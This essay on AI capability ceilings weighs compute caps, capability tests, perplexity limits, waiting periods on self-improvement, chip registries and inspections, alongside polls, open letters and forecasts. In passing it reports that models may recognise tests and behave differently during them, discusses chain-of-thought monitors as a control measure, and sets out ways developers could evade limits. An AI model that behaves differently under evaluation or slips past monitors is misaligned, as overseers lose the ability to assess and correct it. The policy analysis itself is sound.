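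None of these rules limits capability. The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations determines which developers have extra duties, and a developer who fulfils those duties may train a model with a hundred times as much computation. The Commission can remove a model with a dangerous capability from the European market only after someone has built it.

### Capping compute

Training compute is the easiest measure to use for a ceiling on capability, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a little below the European threshold.

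A fixed cap on compute allows more capable systems as training methods improve. If training becomes 3 times as efficient every year, the same compute achieves after two years what would have taken 9 times as much at the start. If it becomes 6 times as efficient every year, the factor is 36. To hold capability steady, a government that began with a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to lower it after two years to about 1.1 × 10²³ in the slower case and 2.8 × 10²² in the faster one. It would also have to know how quickly efficiency was improving, and companies have good commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret.

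Training compute also understates the capability of models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a much more capable one.

These problems matter less if exceeding a compute threshold only triggers a test. In his June essay, Amodei proposed mandatory testing for models above such a threshold. Some harmless models would go through unnecessary tests, and some dangerous ones would fall below the threshold and avoid them. By November he preferred thresholds based on what models can do.

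### Capping test results

Tests come closest to measuring what people worry about, such as whether a model can break into a bank, but their results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer on 20 per cent of its attempts, and the law forbids further training once a model succeeds half the time. The model is well within the limit if it gets one attempt, but if it gets ten independent attempts, it succeeds at least once 89 per cent of the time. A company that wants to stay under a ceiling also has little reason to look for the tools and instructions that bring out a model's best performance.

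Tests also go out of date. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki notes that models had largely mastered the tests of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4. He also expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. A regulator can write new tests, but it has to guess which new abilities to test for.

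Timing is another weakness. A developer usually gets the most important test results after training, when the model already exists and thieves could steal it. Testing partly trained models would help, though it would miss whatever the model learned later in training.

### Capping perplexity

Pachocki proposes measuring capability by perplexity, which developers already track during training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Suppose a text contains four words, each of them one token, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2 as it reaches them. The product is 1/128, or 2⁻⁷. Perplexity averages this over the four words by taking the fourth root and inverting it, which gives 2 to the power 7/4, or about 3.4. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.4 equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better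 prediction, so a ceiling on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores as logarithms. The last column below converts them, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce major new mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

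Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure of capability, because it reflects better methods as well as more chips. It also covers abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki says nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. That supports caution about the next range of scores, but it also means a regulator could not tell from a score which dangers to expect.

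Mint's *Explained* points out that perplexity scores are comparable only for the same text split in the same way. Suppose another model splits the four words into seven tokens and gives the whole text the same probability, 1/128. Its perplexity is 2 to the power 7/7, or 2, although it predicted the text exactly as well as the model that scored 3.4. Dividing by the number of bytes a computer uses to store the text solves this. If the four words take up 20 bytes, both models score 7/20, or 0.35 bits per byte.

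The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal computer code, which it can't share with every competitor. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft got permission to use the test, and that its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies also split text in the same way. A developer could stay within a limit measured on code by training its model on less code and more biology, even though the model would then learn something more dangerous.

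Perplexity also does not reflect most of what a model gains after pretraining. Chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, greatly increases what the model can do, but Pachocki concedes that it does not lower perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If OpenAI's rivals had agreed in 2023 on a ceiling slightly beyond GPT-4, it might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

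Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of any text is unpredictable. If the lowest possible log-perplexity were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, but going from 0.75 to 0.70 would remove a third. Equal drops in the score may therefore represent larger gains as the score gets lower. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

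Perplexity seems most useful for tracking one company's models over time and as an early warning alongside other tests. A legal ceiling based only on perplexity would be easy to evade.

### Capping the speed of self-improvement

No agreed unit exists for measuring how fast AI is improving itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that in November METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A speed limit would require this kind of measurement, but Diario TI reported that Anthropic kept much of the evidence from the public for commercial reasons.

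Amodei proposes a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors. Enforcing it would not require measuring speed. It would apply only to much more capable models and last 60 to 90 days, though a qualified agency could extend it. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and says the driver should stop the car, whereas Amodei would only slow down a little. For the sake of argument, he supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to become extremely capable. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total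 12 to 18 months, a much more serious delay, though still not a stop.

The wait also has loopholes. Someone has to decide when a model is "much more capable", which raises the same problems with tests and perplexity. A company could avoid the wait by making five small improvements instead of one big one. Safety research is exempt, but it can be hard to separate from other research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for building its successor.

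### Who sets the limit, and who enforces it

Three proposals would turn such measurements into limits. OpenAI's leaders want "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They argue that an AI vastly beyond human understanding might be impossible to control even if it had exactly the right goals. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit, Altman called this "a high-level idea" and admitted that it was not a natural position for him.

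Pachocki is more specific about what should be required before developers pass the first limit. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. But he gives no number for that limit, and his post fills none of the other gaps that Constantin found in OpenAI's plan. There is also still no mechanism for people around the world to decide the bounds for AI. OpenAI's founders called for them to do so more than three years ago, in 2023, while admitting that they did not yet know how to design such a mechanism, according to Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

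Amodei wants a law based on five principles: risk assessments, compulsory testing, evaluators inside each company, the waiting period, and minimum safety standards that rise with a model's capability. In June he had asked for a power to block releases. In November he extended the proposal to training and internal use, so that a regulator could act before a dangerous model existed. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says officials would have to follow a clear procedure before blocking anything.

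Anthropic's June framework goes into more detail about enforcement. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days, The Decoder reported. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). The framework has not yet set its capability thresholds.

Barnett and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, drafted the strictest of the three proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence until somebody can show it is safe. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch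 AI's estimate for GPT-4, and restrict research that makes training more efficient.

| Proposal | Measure | Threshold | Checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman | Perplexity and other tests | No number; the first depends on monitorability | Not named | None |
| Amodei | Capability tests; time since training | 60 to 90 days' wait; capability levels left to an agency | Government or licensed testers; evaluators inside companies | Orders blocking training, internal use or release; fines in the June framework |
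| MIRI | Training compute | 10²⁴ operations; 10²³ for post-training | An international body that tracks chips | Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force |

Only MIRI's draft contains a ceiling, and governments seem least likely to adopt it. Companies would find OpenAI's proposal easiest to accept, partly because it does not yet require them to give anything up. It may still need a government's help, since competitors who agree to limit their products can break competition law. Amodei acknowledges this problem for his own plan, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

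### Checking chips, buildings and companies

The 1963 test ban covered the nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* uses this to argue that a speed limit on self-improvement would be unenforceable, because nobody outside a data centre can count improvements the way satellites can count missiles. This is a strong objection to verifying a speed limit from a distance, but inspectors can go inside data centres and count chips.

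A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments could register each one at the factory and check later that it was still where its owner said. A registry would miss chips that were sold before it began, smuggled, or made secretly by a country. If it covered ten million chips and lost track of 1 per cent, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a frontier training run. A registry also wouldn't show who is using a chip over the internet, which is why Amodei wants limits on China's remote access to data centres as well as on chip exports.

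MIRI's draft would place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring. Clusters below this limit may not stay harmless as training becomes more efficient. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If training efficiency tripled every year, after two years the same chips could do equivalent work in less than seven months. If it grew sixfold every year, they would need 50 days. This is why the draft also restricts research, which a chip registry can't detect.

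Inspectors who visit a data centre can find out more by examining records of what the chips did. Yonadav Shavit suggested in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips could save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training and check whether the results matched. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, inspectors who repeated 50 at random would have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one.

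This method checks the training runs that a developer declares. To find an undeclared run, inspectors would have to account for what the chips did the rest of the time, and a developer could disguise training as ordinary work for customers. Inspectors would also see many trade secrets. A government that fears spying may refuse to admit them, especially to data centres its military uses.

Embedded evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. They could read plans, question staff and notice if a company labeled capability research as safety work, which counting chips would not reveal. METR's finding about Anthropic's speed shows how useful such access can be. But Mowshowitz writes that companies have not given evaluators everything an employee can see, because they want to protect their intellectual property.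 Evaluators can miss what companies hide, and under the voluntary arrangements they can report a problem but not stop a training run. They also can't monitor a company or government that refuses them access.

A domestic law could combine all three methods fairly easily, since a government can punish a company that keeps inspectors out. Chip counts and inspections of declared data centres seem the most realistic methods between rival governments. They would support a cap on compute much better than a limit on perplexity or on the speed of self-improvement.

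### Who would control the regulator?

Many objections to a ceiling concern the people who would run it. Amodei already faces the charge of regulatory capture, which goes back to the economist George Stigler. His *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI safe but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

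Amodei's proposals partly protect against both dangers. They exempt smaller companies, and the June version limited the power to block a model to four kinds of risk and called for safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic suggested a system that rates and assigns evaluators, to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. These measures would help a start-up until it reached the frontier, when it would face the full cost of compliance.

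The fight over state laws offers better evidence of self-interest. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that OpenAI published in June and found much more detail on how federal law should override state law than on how to measure risk, set thresholds or assess models. Amodei says federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. But Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that a draft Anthropic bill that came to light in October would have overridden state laws. Voters should probably judge both companies by the bills they lobby for.

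A body that can forbid everyone else from building powerful AI gains power itself, particularly if it exempts its own government's armed forces. OpenAI's founders warned in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Supporters of MIRI's draft can reply that 16 H100s cost several hundred thousand dollars new, so hardly anyone keeps that many at home and inspectors would visit data centres instead.

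The reply weakens as training methods improve. If training became 3 times as efficient each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about two after two years to give the same protection. At 6 times, it would have to fall to less than one. Either the surveillance would have to spread to small businesses and universities, or the ban on efficiency research would have to work. That ban would restrict what scientists may study and publish.

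### Rivals abroad and benefits delayed

Many politicians fear that an American ceiling would let China overtake the United States. If China kept going at full speed and each 90-day wait set American companies back the whole 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual setback would be smaller, because companies could keep using their older models for research. Amodei also wants export controls to slow China down in the meantime.

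The New Indian Express objects that in his September essay he asks America to slow down and extend its lead at the same time. The newspaper applies the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state that is behind stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. By that reasoning, telling Beijing about AI accidents might achieve more than withholding chips. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, but it does not limit AI development in either country. MIRI proposes binding both countries, so that neither has to slow down alone, but each would have to trust the verification.

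A ceiling would also delay whatever good the forbidden models could do. Amodei, who feels this personally, writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. OpenAI also cites new treatments and faster science as reasons to keep building.

Suppose a new model would save a million lives a year. A 90-day delay would then lead to about 250,000 deaths that the model would have prevented. If the catastrophe that the delay is meant to avert would kill all eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, provided it cut the risk by more than about 0.003 percentage points. A 50-year halt would lose 50 million lives and would have to cut the risk by more than 0.6 points. Someone who thinks the danger is around 10 per cent could accept either, but only if the extra time reduced the risk by enough. A 90-day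 delay might well do so if engineers spent it studying the model, but if they spent it preparing an even larger training run for day 91, lives could be lost without reducing the risk.

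## Opinion surveys, open letters and expert forecasts

A government that wanted to slow AI would need voters to at least tolerate the delay. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. It is harder to find out what they would give up to slow it down, or whether the issue would change their vote.

### Too fast for most Americans

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026 about the speed of AI development in the United States (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four per cent answered "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans chose "too fast".

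Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, before the summer's break-ins by AI agents, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace about right, 2 per cent thought it too slow, and 16 per cent were not sure. Among people who gave a view, the share answering "too quickly" fell from 75 per cent in February to 65 per cent in September. It would be odd if Americans had grown calmer over that summer, so the drop is probably due to many undecided people picking the middle answer when they aren't offered "not sure".

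Other pollsters got quite different numbers. YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent saying "too fast" in May, while *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September poll in which only half of voters did. The differences between pollsters are therefore larger than any change over the year that these polls could detect.

Americans are also more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with 34 per cent in the median country and 16 per cent in South Korea. The survey did not include China, whose government worries American politicians most.

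### A pause, but not a stop

The wording of a question matters most when it concerns a moratorium. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults taken from 29 September to 5 October 2025, just under two thirds supported an "immediate pause" until safety is proven. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 American adults taken on 16–18 September 2026, found that most wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it.

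Opinion probably did not shift that much in a year. Six days before the CBS poll began, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that two thirds of voters backed a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The difference in wording is a better explanation, because "until safety is proven" gives people a reason for the pause and suggests that it will end, while "stop" does neither. In practice the two could have the same effect, because nobody has agreed what would count as proof.

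Bryson Gillette's respondents rated each policy separately, so they could support incompatible policies. Nearly three quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development, and more than a third must have backed both this and an immediate pause. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, although their favourite option was heavy regulation. The firm conducted the poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Respondents read about the benefits and risks of advanced AI before giving their views on policy.

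Making respondents choose between two options avoids such contradictions, but the wording can slant the result. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reported that 77 per cent of the 2,123 adults in the May 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". The other 23 per cent preferred rapid progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The first option combined going slowly with getting it right, which few people oppose, so the 77 per cent figure probably overstates support for going slower.

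### Whether anyone votes on it

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. These results are mildly encouraging for supporters of restraint, but respondents didn't have to choose between the aims, so they could call human control important without ranking it above the others.

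The public might have something to lose from a pause in AI development. In an ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in autumn 2026, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 33 per cent saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction, but half said AI was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83 per cent considered curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as able as human experts. Support for a pause would probably be lower if pollsters asked about one that would delay a cancer treatment by two years.

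The midterm elections of November 2026 were a better test, because voters had to choose between candidates who differed on many things. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one.

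David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters who oppose data centres want a pause on AI itself. The CBS exit poll gives him some support, since voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were also the ones who opposed a data centre nearby. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, disagrees. Of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres, about 33 restrictive ones passed, but the campaigns were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services.

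Landes seems closer to the truth about why people voted as they did, but their motives may not matter much to a developer who needs the building. If enough towns refuse data centres because of the noise, training still gets more expensive, unless another county accepts them.

The industry noticed the public mood. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by *The Intercept* which found that the two biggest AI campaign networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The newsletter also notes that voters do not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

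Voters who do care also lack an obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either one. Many people doubt that they have much influence. In an August 2024 survey, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 59 per cent of Americans thought they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. Two thirds of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected somebody to build superhuman AI, although 64 per cent thought that nobody should build it, or at least not before confirming that people could control it.

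### What AI researchers prefer

AI researchers are more divided than the public. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15 per cent. AI Impacts asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress.

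The result is reliable only if the many people who did not reply hold similar views to those who did. The true share wanting slower progress could range from 5 per cent, if none of the non-respondents wanted it, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but with so many replies missing, a three-point gap between "slower" and "faster" is too small to show which view is more common. The answers are also three years old and predate AI agents that break into companies.

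The survey asked about the danger in several ways, with each version going to a different random group:

| Event whose probability researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment and so can't be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts had found the same gap between the medians in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps people find a disaster more believable when the question describes how it would happen. I would not base a policy on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. There is much stronger evidence that many researchers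 consider the risk well above zero.

Concern about the risk doesn't necessarily lead researchers to favour a halt. In a survey of 475 researchers published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, more than 70 per cent opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence until people could fully control it. Full control is a demanding condition, so someone could oppose this halt but favour a shorter one. In a Pew survey of 1,013 American AI experts from August to October 2024, 56 per cent worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, compared with 58 per cent of the public. The experts and the public may therefore disagree less about whether to regulate AI than about whether to halt its development.

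### Three open letters

The signatories of an open letter select themselves, so the letter doesn't show how common its view is. It does show who is willing to ask for something publicly, which an anonymous survey can't.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. Some early signatures were fake, so the institute had to start checking signatures.

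No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, and there is no sign that he was complying with it. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and launched it that July. His signature may have been sincere, since someone can want a pause and still compete if there isn't one. However, he gave up nothing by signing, and a pause would have given his company time to catch up.

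The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people later added their names. This mixture is good evidence that the issue doesn't belong to one political camp, but weaker evidence of expertise, since most signatories had never built an AI model.

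Companies kept developing more capable models after the statement. In 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which is still in committee. The statement may have helped them find support for the bill, but Sanders was already a critic of the industry, and that year's incidents gave politicians other reasons to support it.

Staff of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Its aim, pacing, is milder than a pause or a prohibition. Employees are unusual signatories because they can see models that outsiders can't and may risk their jobs by speaking. When 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in June 2024 for the right to warn the public about AI risks, six withheld their names. But employees could also benefit from a slower race if it protected the lead of the company whose shares they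 own.

Within two months of the staff letter, OpenAI had paused some of its training and Dario Amodei had published an essay with almost the same title as the letter. OpenAI's pause followed directly from the Hugging Face attack, which also happened in July. The letter could still have contributed by making it easier for executives to slow down without losing staff, but that effect would be hard to see from outside.

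### Forecasting restraint

Bryson Gillette also asked people in autumn 2025 what they thought would happen: 67 per cent expected superhuman AI to arrive, and 23 per cent expected something to prevent it. The 23 per cent include people who thought the technology itself would fall short, so the share who predicted successful restraint by governments was smaller.

Specialists have a poor record of forecasting AI, though they might do better than the public. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and for "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting politics and economics. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores. Forecasts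 in the AI Impacts surveys also changed quickly. In 2022, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, the estimate was 2047.

Experts have also overestimated how quickly AI would progress. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employed radiologists in 2026.

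Predicting a treaty requires a different skill because treaties depend on what governments will do. Kennedy's fear about the spread of nuclear weapons proved too pessimistic, while anyone who expected in 2014 that talks on autonomous weapons would soon produce a treaty was too optimistic. Forecasters can get better at predicting frequent events such as elections, but major arms treaties are rare and differ widely.

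A forecast about a treaty is also hard to check afterwards. Suppose one person gives a binding treaty on advanced AI a 2 per cent chance by 2030 and another gives it 30 per cent. If there is no treaty, both can say they expected that. The outcome favours the first person only slightly, since the first gave it a 98 per cent chance and the second gave it 70. But the difference between the two forecasts matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to pay for negotiators and inspectors.

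The definition of an event can change a forecast as much as the forecaster's judgement does. A treaty might count once governments sign it, or only once the United States and China have both ratified it and let inspectors in. The November 2026 agreement to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons would count as further talks, but not as binding limits. Similarly, OpenAI's 11-day pause would count in a forecast of whether any leading company would stop training, but not in one of whether the industry would stop for six months.
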